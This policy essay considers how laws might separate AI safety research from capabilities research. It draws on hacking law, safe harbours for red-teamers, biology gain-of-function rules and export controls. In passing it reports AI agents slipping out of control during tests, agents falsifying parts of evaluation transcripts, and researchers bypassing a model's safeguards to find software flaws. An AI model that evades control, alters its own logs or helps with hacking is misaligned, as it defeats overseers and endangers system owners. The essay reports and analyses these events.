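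California is testing how far ordinary liability reaches. In November it sued OpenAI under its law against unfair business practices, and it also calls the company a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. The court has not yet ruled.

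Some of OpenAI's responses would be reasonable conditions for an exemption. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype, closed it to researchers, and tightened its controls even though this slowed research. A statute could require strong containment before such an evaluation starts, and secure storage of any unusually dangerous model afterwards.

The incident also makes the inspector's job harder. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes they saw were small, but an inspector who relies on a company's logs would need some assurance that the models being tested could not edit those logs.

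### What counts as good faith

Companies can authorise tests of their own models, but outside researchers often lack permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under this law for good-faith security research. The department's policy defines such research by its purpose, how it is conducted and how the results are used.

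The researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must follow a plan designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use the information primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. HackerOne's conditions for AI research are very similar, and under either definition a researcher who demands money for the findings may lose protection. *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (Crowell & Moring, 2022) explains that prosecutors should consider both what the person did and what they intended.

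The definition would need changes before it could separate safety research from capabilities research. The word "solely" is too strict for work with mixed aims. The company's honesty experiment would not qualify, because the company wants a model that is both more honest and more useful. Replacing "solely" with "primarily" would allow the experiment to qualify, but would bring back the usual weakness of a purpose test.

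The standard of conduct is more useful, although people can disagree about whether someone met it. OpenAI designed an isolated environment for its hacking test, and California says it was inadequate. A law would need to define adequate containment. Otherwise, much of the argument over what "designed to avoid any harm" requires would happen after the damage had occurred.

The condition on results is probably the best part to borrow. A clause could withdraw the exemption from a company that trains its products on the evaluation tasks, the transcripts or the model that evaluators strengthened for the test. This would let evaluators elicit capabilities as fully as they need to while reducing the commercial benefit. An inspector could check training data and track copies of the model, which is easier than working out why a team ran an experiment. Engineers could still use what they remembered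 from the evaluation.

The 2022 policy gives researchers limited protection. It guides federal prosecutors but gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, so a company can still sue a researcher who tested its system.

### A safe harbour for AI testers

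In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise broader protection to people who test their models in good faith. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) Companies would give these researchers legal protection by promising not to sue them, and technical protection by promising not to suspend their accounts for the research. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, or researchers could appeal against a suspension.

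Protection from account suspension matters because a researcher without an account cannot test a model that runs on the company's computers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) quotes a warning from Longpre and colleagues that legal safe harbours "still do not prevent account suspensions". A researcher who uses one account for several projects might avoid a risky project for fear of losing them all.

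That rulemaking began with a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who asked for permission to break technical locks on AI models in order to study bias. Supporters widened the request to cover other harmful outputs. One group proposed the term "alignment research", but academics persuaded it to use "trustworthiness" instead, because people use that word more often and define it more broadly. Opponents complained that the exemption had no clear limits, and some worried that it would cover DVD players and televisions with AI features.

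The Copyright Office called the research socially important but recommended against the exemption, because the law on technical locks did not seem to be what was stopping the research. It reasoned that a researcher who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with valid details, and so has not broken a lock. Likewise, a researcher who hits a limit on the number of requests and waits longer before each new attempt is complying with the limit.

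This did not make the techniques lawful in every respect. The Office said it was not approving the use of new accounts to get around a ban, only finding that this particular law did not cover it. A company could still enforce its terms of service or close the new account. An exemption would have removed a legal barrier that probably did not exist and left the contract in place. Lawmakers could likewise exempt AI safety research from a new pause while companies' own terms still kept outsiders away from the models.

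The question may come up again in the current round of copyright exemptions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten classes of new or contested exemptions. The Office plans to renew nearly all existing exemptions, including one for good-faith security research. That exemption does not protect against other laws.

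### Authorised testing in the state bills of 2026

State lawmakers have mostly written rules for the companies that develop frontier models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from a group that campaigns for security researchers, reviewed ten measures in seven states. Four of the measures had become law by August. None of the ten made researchers liable for anything or gave them a safe harbour.

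The bills differ in how they describe the danger that companies must plan for. A Michigan bill refers to cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" an AI model, without distinguishing a criminal from a tester hired by the system's owner. California's law and several others with similar wording cover a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This wording would not cover a test directed by a person, but it might cover an authorised test that an AI agent runs on its own.

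Connecticut's law is the most careful. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner authorised, that damages the integrity or availability of a system or its data. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, and a company does not have to plan for it as one of the risks the law covers. However, the law does not forbid the company from treating the tester as a criminal and blocking the tester's request.

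These laws apply only to disasters. California's threshold, for example, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test would cause. The campaigners worry that companies will respond with broad filters anyway, because a model cannot easily distinguish a hired tester from a thief. They admit that this is an inference. Companies were already using such filters. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them, and they had to use an open model on their own computers.

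The group wants every bill to say that nothing in it requires a company to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user has permission to test. A company's lawyers could then cite this clause when an auditor asks why the company allows requests that look like hacking. The clause would change the bills very little, since they do not require such restrictions now. But permission from a system's owner does not affect whether a test makes AI more capable. A hired tester can work carefully, report every flaw, and still produce thousands of graded hacking attempts that a developer would want to train on.

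## Dual-use research of concern in biology

Some virologists create a danger in order to study it, as evaluators do when they strengthen an AI model to see how well it can hack. Since 2012, the US government has tried to restrict the riskiest of this work without stopping research that protects people from disease. One of its policies explicitly exempted protective research, and an expert panel later voted unanimously to remove the exemption.

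### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

The researchers defended the experiments as preparation for a pandemic. If health officials knew which changes would let the virus spread between mammals, they could watch for those changes in birds and start work on vaccines early. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon. Most critics accepted that the researchers meant well, so a purpose test would probably have exempted the work.

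In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped this kind of work and did not resume until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In March 2012, after reading revised versions of the papers, the board changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full.

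GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, found that such experiments have taught scientists a lot about how pathogens infect people and spread. It found broad agreement that the experiments can be dangerous, but not on how far they have led directly to vaccines or treatments. The auditors relied mostly on commentaries, policy reports and interviews with eight experts, so these findings reflect opinion rather than measured outcomes.

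### Lists of agents and effects

The United States Government (2012) issued a policy that March covering "dual use research of concern", which is research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge or products that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security on a large scale.

Almost any study of a dangerous microbe might meet that description, so the policy narrowed it with two lists. The first had 15 agents, including Ebola, the anthrax bacterium and the deadliest bird flu viruses. The second had seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Agencies had to review a project if it involved a listed agent and "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" a listed effect. This wording combines a purpose test with an effect test that covers both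 expected and actual results. The policy therefore applied to a researcher who created a more dangerous virus by accident as well as one who set out to do it.

One of the seven effects, disrupting immunity to an agent, has its own small exemption, because it counts only if done "without clinical or agricultural justification".

The agency funding the research decided whether it was dual-use research of concern by reviewing proposals and progress reports. It could then ask for changes to the experiment or stricter safety measures, ask the researchers to leave details out of a publication, classify the results as secret, or refuse funding. A companion policy in 2014 made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying such research first.

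The 2012 policy relied mainly on reports to catch unexpected, worrying results. Agencies could check annual progress reports for such results and could ask an institution to notify them if it found any. Without such a request, people outside the laboratory might not learn of a dangerous result for months.

A list of agents is easy to apply because a laboratory knows whether it has Ebola. But a list can't include a virus that nobody has discovered yet, and adding one later can be disruptive. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes this problem for a separate list of dangerous agents that laboratories must register to handle. Officials told the auditors that adding the virus behind COVID-19 during the pandemic would have burdened clinics and testing laboratories with inspections and reports.

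### The exclusion for vaccines and surveillance

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted a new review process.

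HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. It does not list specific agents. An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature never count as enhanced, however dangerous they are. If a funding agency reasonably anticipated that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to send the proposal to a departmental panel before funding it.

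The exclusion comes right after these definitions. Pathogens "are not considered to be enhanced" if researchers modify their transmissibility or virulence during "surveillance activities, including sampling and sequencing", or "activities associated with developing and producing vaccines", such as making strains that grow quickly. The wording comes almost unchanged from *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, which OSTP, the White House science office, published in January 2017.

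The clause exempts work based on the type of activity, regardless of its effect. If a basic research laboratory and a vaccine laboratory made the same virus, only the basic research project would need departmental review. The clause is even written on the assumption that the exempt work may have made the virus more dangerous.

Neither document includes a justification, but there are good practical reasons for an exclusion. Vaccine manufacturers often need to grow a virus in bulk and may have to alter it to make it grow fast enough. Sending each new flu strain to a panel in Washington could delay the vaccine. Surveillance teams also have to work quickly during an outbreak, and collecting and sequencing samples usually does not enhance a virus.

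The vaccine half is much harder to defend, because "associated with" is so broad. Both bird flu teams had argued that their work would help with vaccines. A laboratory might also create a virus that escapes existing immunity to test whether a new vaccine would stop it. A review panel should see that experiment, even though it is clearly associated with developing a vaccine.

It is hard to tell how much hazardous work avoided review this way, because projects covered by the exclusion never reached the panel. By September 2022 the panel had reviewed only three proposals, all on influenza and all referred by a single NIH institute. Two of them involved the deadliest kinds of bird flu, so that institute at least did not treat every flu project as vaccine research.

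The small number of referrals may also reflect confusion over the forecast. GAO criticised HHS for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told the auditors that some people might read it as more likely than not, and others as certain. HHS officials agreed that more clarity would help, while NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough. Yet the NIH institute that made all three referrals had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer doubtful cases. GAO recommended a standard definition in January 2023, and HHS had still not adopted one by December 2025.

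The framework also did little about unexpected results, because the panel reviewed only proposals. Funding agencies could attach conditions to approved projects, including regular review of results, but a project that had not been referred faced only ordinary grant monitoring and any dual-use rules that applied.

### The vote to remove the exclusion

The NSABB voted in January 2023 to recommend ending what it called "blanket exclusions" for surveillance and vaccine work. The board said reviewers should ask whether a project could produce an enhanced pathogen, not which method the researchers planned to use (NSABB 2023). It also wanted an urgent review process to avoid delaying research critical to public health or national security.

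The Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023), from experts at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the change, but several virologists did not. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), Seema Lakdawala of Emory University warned that surveillance systems were already struggling with the oversight of H5N1 and that more review would slow efforts to understand outbreaks. Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University argued that the largest new threats come from nature, not laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected to the forecast itself, because scientists don't know enough to predict how well an altered virus will spread.

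Mark Denison, a board member, shared some of these worries. He thought the draft mixed up surveillance and vaccine discovery with gain-of-function research and had no quick way to release harmless projects from oversight, but the vote was still unanimous.

The board was right about the principle, because coming from a vaccine project doesn't make a virus any safer. But the virologists had a good point about speed, because a panel that had handled three proposals in about five years had not shown that it could review many urgent ones.

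### The dispute over the EcoHealth Alliance grant

A grant for research on bat coronaviruses shows how people can argue over a definition years after the experiment. In 2014 NIH began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how viruses pass from animals to people. Some of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. During the funding pause, NIH staff asked whether the pause covered planned experiments with altered bat viruses. They decided in 2016 that it did not, but required the researchers to stop and tell NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

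In one later experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that this was an unexpected result. It also maintained that the project had never needed departmental review, because nobody had shown that the original bat viruses could infect people. It accused EcoHealth of failing to report the result promptly, which EcoHealth denied, pointing to a progress report from 2018. (NIH added that these viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have turned into it.)

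Politicians argued about whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Senator Rand Paul said it had, using the term in its broad scientific sense. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that awarded the grant, denied it, using the government's narrower definition. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told a House committee that the answer depended on the definition, and that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense of the term.

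It is hard to judge a forecast once the outcome is known. After the mice became sick, critics considered the experiment obviously risky, while NIH could reply that the rule depended only on what experts had anticipated beforehand. The government eventually acted largely on failures to report and supervise the work, which are easier to prove. It suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred the organisation from receiving federal funds for five years.

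The limit on growth was the best part of the arrangement because it set in advance which result should make the researchers stop. EcoHealth and NIH still disagreed about whether the results had exceeded the limit.

### The 2024 policy and its replacement

The White House issued a policy in May 2024 to replace both the dual-use rules and the 2017 process. It had two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research, with a longer list of agents and effects than the earlier rules. Category 2, which received the closest scrutiny, covered research expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or to bring back an extinct one. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules would send more studies to special review than before, but were narrower than an earlier proposal.

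The government appears to have followed the board on vaccines and surveillance. Category 2 depended on the pathogen the research could be expected to produce, and it had no blanket exclusion like the one in 2017. Researchers assessed their own proposals first, their institutions checked the assessment, and the funding agency made the final decision. Researchers also had to keep assessing the work as it went on, and a surprising result could bring a project into either category.

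Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to replace it. The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, could have significant consequences for society, and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These outcomes closely match the seven effects on the 2012 list, but the order did not limit them to listed agents.

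Experts quoted soon afterwards by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called the wording vague and too broad, and feared that it would stop studies with little risk and large benefits. In June 2025, NIH suspended funding for projects it considered dangerous, and this fear proved partly correct. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, puts the number of projects halted in 2025 at 40. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the halted work was on antibodies.

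On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) adopted a policy that replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. The policy bans federal funding for work on biological agents if the work could seriously harm society and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of the seven outcomes. If a project could *potentially* have such an outcome, an independent review body must first advise whether it meets the definition of banned research.

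The policy improves on its predecessors by defining a potential outcome as one that experts in the field would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. However, it does not define "substantial risk", the term that determines whether a project is banned or merely reviewed. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the HHS office for health emergencies, calls the result "a single, clear standard". Lipsitch disagrees, telling *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" depending on how agencies apply it, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

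The policy has no exclusion for vaccine research. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefit of medical countermeasures against the possible harm to society, and the introduction states that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. A vaccine researcher still has to guess how large a benefit would keep a risky experiment outside the ban. Emergencies and national security cases qualify for a faster review, limited to 30 days, much as the NSABB had suggested.

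The new policy is also the strictest about unexpected results. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposal meets the definitions and keep checking this as they work. If a project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result of this kind can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous.

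Prompt reporting is sensible, but punishing a scientist for failing to recognise an unexpected result will make people avoid harmless work that is close to what the policy restricts. The American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society has a stake because it represents many of the affected researchers, but the tuberculosis projects are a fairly good example of what it fears.

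Implementation was due in mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies have issued their guidance and the new review process exists.

### What an AI law could borrow

The vaccine exclusion is a reason not to exempt "interpretability" or "alignment" by name. Companies would have a stronger incentive than virologists to describe their work as associated with the protected field, because a more capable model is worth a lot of money, while a more transmissible flu virus has no buyers. An AI law could follow the NSABB's approach and regulate a project according to the model it is likely to produce, with a fast review for urgent safety work.

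The rule on surprises would probably work better in AI than in biology. A company can test a model several times during training without endangering anyone nearby, provided it contains the model properly. The company with the honesty experiment could agree beforehand with the regulator on the largest acceptable gain in programming or AI research ability, then stop and notify the regulator if the model exceeded it. The EcoHealth dispute suggests the company and the regulator should also agree on the exact test and who runs it. This clause would be much easier to enforce than one that relied only on what the company had anticipated.

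AI has no obvious equivalent to the list of agents. Ebola is a particular virus, but general capability can come from more data, a better training method or more compute. A law could cover every model trained with more than a certain number of operations, which is easy to check, but the limit would need frequent changes because more efficient training methods would let companies build equally capable models below it. The list of effects is more useful, because legislators could name abilities such as breaking into secure networks or designing better AI systems, and evaluators could test for them.

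The 2026 policy does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. Its restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of barring funds for it. This approach is defensible in biology because a design cannot infect anyone until somebody builds it. In AI research, there may be no later step at which to intervene, because the trained model is already the dangerous product.

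Biology's rules also depend on federal funding, which AI companies do not need. A university that breaks the rules can lose its grants, but a laboratory with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow them and may lose future funding and contracts if it does not. The 2026 policy states that stopping all such research would require further legislation. An AI company that pays for its own chips would have even less to lose under a funding rule, so Congress or a state would have to impose the duty directly and enforce it with fines, licences or court orders.

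Institutional review would need changes too. Universities already have biosafety committees, and the 2026 policy requires a review group of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest. An AI company could set up a similar group, but employees who own shares would have a conflict in nearly every case. Alex John London, an ethicist on the NSABB, doubted that institutions should do so much of the oversight even in biology, since the harm from a mistake would not stay local. His concern is a good argument for giving outside inspectors the final decision on large AI projects.

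Reviewers of AI research could not decide every case as slowly as reviewers in biology do. The new biology review body has 90 days, where practicable, to review an ordinary proposal, and an AI company might run hundreds of small experiments in that time. A workable AI rule would have to let most of those experiments start without permission and reserve outside review for large training runs and unexpected gains in capability.

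## Export-control exclusions for open research and computer security work

American export rules on research depend largely on whether the researchers mean to publish, so officials avoid most of the work biosafety reviewers do to predict what an experiment will produce. This openness test is about forty years old and fairly easy to apply, but in AI it often exempts the wrong projects. A company can publish a way to make models more capable without a licence, yet may need one if it tests its model for dangerous knowledge and sensibly keeps the results secret.

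### How a conversation can be an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and information with both civilian and military uses. The regulations use "technology" to mean the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of a company's private instructions for producing Nipah virus. The State Department runs a separate, stricter set of rules for weapons and related technical data.

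Under the deemed-export rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Texas who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported it to China. The rule does not apply to colleagues who have become American citizens or permanent residents.

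Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the information, the country and the likely use. Most AI research has escaped these rules because the control list hardly covers it. Until the summer of 2026, export law applied to AI almost entirely through chips, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A researcher who finds a better training method can therefore usually tell a foreign colleague about it, even if it is unpublished. Export law becomes a problem when the work involves a listed subject such as chips, pathogens or hacking tools, or when the government decides to control the models themselves.

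### What the openness test exempts

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from university laboratories. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities were responsible for very little of the leakage. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 followed in 1985. It set the policy that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify any results it needed to keep secret. (Classification has constitutional limits of its own.)

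Two exclusions now carry out this policy. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes information that is already public, for example in a library or on an open website, and unpublished work that researchers send to a journal or the organisers of an open conference. Section 734.8 applies earlier, while the research is under way. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), it excludes technology that arises from fundamental research if the technology "is intended to be published". The definition of fundamental research, reproduced in SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, requires that people in the field ordinarily publish such results and that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions" for proprietary or national security reasons.

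Suppose a university professor and a Chinese doctoral student are designing a circuit that would let AI chips use less power. This is capabilities research, because it would make AI cheaper to run, and advanced chip designs are among the things the United States most wants to keep from China. But the pair plan to publish, so they can discuss all of the project's results, including the failures. They could do so even if every journal rejected the paper, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treat research as fundamental if the researchers intend to publish it.

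The exclusion covers the project's results but not all of its inputs. If a chipmaker lends the laboratory its confidential design files, the student may need a licence to see them. The University of California warns its researchers that a non-disclosure agreement covering controlled information can create this problem even in fundamental research.

Suppose the chipmaker also offers to fund the project if it can approve the papers. If the university agrees, it loses the exclusion. Oklahoma State University tells its staff that research stops being fundamental once the university or its researchers accept such restrictions on publication. The professor could let the sponsor check a draft for the sponsor's own secrets without losing the exclusion. But if the sponsor had a right to block the paper, the same conversation with the student could count as an export. Berkeley Lab adds that researchers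 also lose the exclusion if they agree to limit who may join the team by citizenship, so a laboratory that keeps foreigners out as a precaution can bring itself under the rules.

A company can use the exclusion too. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) treated business research as fundamental to the extent that staff were free to publish it without restriction or delay for proprietary reasons. The government rewrote this passage in 2016 but kept the principle. The chipmaker might run the circuit project itself, with a Chinese engineer on the team, and plan to publish. If the managers realise in the sixth month how much the design is worth and decide to keep it secret, the restricted results become subject to the regulations from that decision onwards, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notes to the rule. The company may then need a licence to go on discussing the design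 with an engineer who helped invent it.

An inspector could apply this test without understanding the circuit, by reading the funding contract and checking whether the team had published its earlier work. The word "intended" weakens the test, because until a paper comes out, the inspector has only the company's promise to publish. A company could use the exclusion for a year and then change its mind. An AI law that borrowed the test would need a publication deadline and a penalty for missing it.

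### The encryption program that counted as a weapon

Encryption was the main exception to the openness test. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program, and a paper about it. The department replied that he did, because the US Munitions List included encryption software.

Snuffle also showed that a list of permitted and forbidden activities can treat closely related pieces of mathematics differently. The government restricted ciphers but not hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint that reveals whether anyone has changed the file. Bernstein had found a simple way to turn a hash function into a cipher.

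Bernstein sued in 1995. In 1996, a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech. She then ruled that the licensing scheme restrained it unconstitutionally, because officials could delay publication without firm deadlines or prompt court review. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed 2–1 in 1999, but only for source code, which people can read. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

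*Governing AI R&D* stresses that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and that courts have since considered how functional software is when deciding how far to protect it. It says the First Amendment is likely to protect the algorithms behind AI models but probably not their weights, the numbers that training produces. This would make a requirement to get a licence before publishing AI research much easier to challenge than a limit on large training runs.

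Encryption still gets special treatment. Under section 734.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), published encryption software remains subject to export controls unless its source code is public and meets some further conditions. A legislature can evidently exempt open research in general but withhold the exemption from a subject it considers unusually dangerous.

### Confidential safety tests and foreign experts

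The openness test made sense for export controls because they keep information from particular foreigners, which is pointless once anyone can read it in a library. A limit on capabilities research aims instead to prevent or delay the discovery itself, and publication spreads a discovery further. A law could still require researchers to publish exempt safety work, but the purpose would be to make secret capabilities research less profitable.

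People who test AI models for biological risks already worry about export controls burdening safety research. Bloomfield and colleagues describe evaluators who ask a model to design pathogen sequences, write matching laboratory instructions and discuss ideas for weapons. The prompts, answers and reports may all contain controlled information. Publishing them would be reckless, but a company that keeps them confidential generally loses both exclusions. Training the model only on public data does not solve this, because the model may combine public facts into something new.

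Many of the best experts in this small field are not American. Bloomfield and colleagues write that an export licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company can delay its product, risk breaking the law, or leave foreign experts out of the tests, which would probably make the tests worse.

The burden depends heavily on nationality and on which agency's rules apply. The Commerce Department's rules often require no licence for sharing biological technology with the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. A British virologist could usually join the tests, while a Brazilian one might need a licence. If the information concerns an agent modified for military use, the State Department's rules apply, and the British virologist would need permission too, because the exemptions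 in those rules for Britain, Canada and Australia do not cover biological agents. Either agency can authorise repeated transfers over several years, which should help a company with a settled team more than one that brings in a new specialist for each test.

Commerce Department rules also forbid American testers to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. A tester who gets a model to explain how to modify a dangerous virus might wonder whether this counts as such a service. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, and want the government to say so.

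Their argument is mostly legal analysis, and they do not name a company that cancelled a test. They have some support from OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for a general authorisation to replace individual licences. It has an interest in needing fewer licences, but the delay still matters if a test takes three weeks and permission takes five.

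The controls also do some good by giving companies a reason to test models carefully before release. A company might be responsible for an illegal export if it releases a model that can give foreign users controlled biological information. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive while creating a safe harbour for the tests. Approved organisations could work with specialists from low-risk countries without a licence for each one. In return, they might have to screen their staff, follow biosecurity procedures, keep records and accept audits. This would be a better template for an AI law than the fundamental-research exclusion, because testers could keep dangerous results secret without losing protection.

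### The 2025 rule on model weights

The US government first tried to control AI models themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), the new rule required a licence to send a model's weights to any country if training the model had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would refuse applications by default.

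Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that the control covered only closed weights, so a company that posted its model for anyone to download needed no licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a second exclusion, for any model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one. If somebody published a model that had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, companies could also export closed models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. There is little point in guarding a model when a rival can download a better one. But the effect was strange for a rule about dangerous technology, because a company could release its weights to everyone without a licence but needed one to share them only with a careful laboratory abroad.

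The rule did let some foreign organisations receive closed weights. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the exception depended on where the recipient was headquartered and located, and how securely it would store the weights. A company in Britain could have qualified whether it wanted to study the model's safety or build a competitor, while a safety institute in Brazil would have needed a licence that officials were inclined to refuse.

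Nobody found out how well this would work. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that Commerce announced two days before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule. The rule formally remained in place until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it.

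The November rule instead restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. It has an activity exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, because the Bureau does not think they pose the same threat. Data centres will have to find out what their customers are training, much as an inspector would under a pause on capabilities research.

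Open models still get lighter treatment elsewhere. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models, which is not public, apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the practical reason for excluding open models from export controls: nobody can contain a model once it is published. This is true, but it is a better argument for reviewing open models before release than for leaving them alone.

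### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone.

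The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do the same. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called the bypass much more serious, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the report down, but it named the models that had reproduced the results.

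The order's legal basis was uncertain. Commerce had imposed a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect and without the usual public rulemaking. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The Bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and Harvard Law Review considers it a stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the technology behind it. Commerce could respond that a rival can train its own model on enough of those replies. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members doubted the existing law went that far. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

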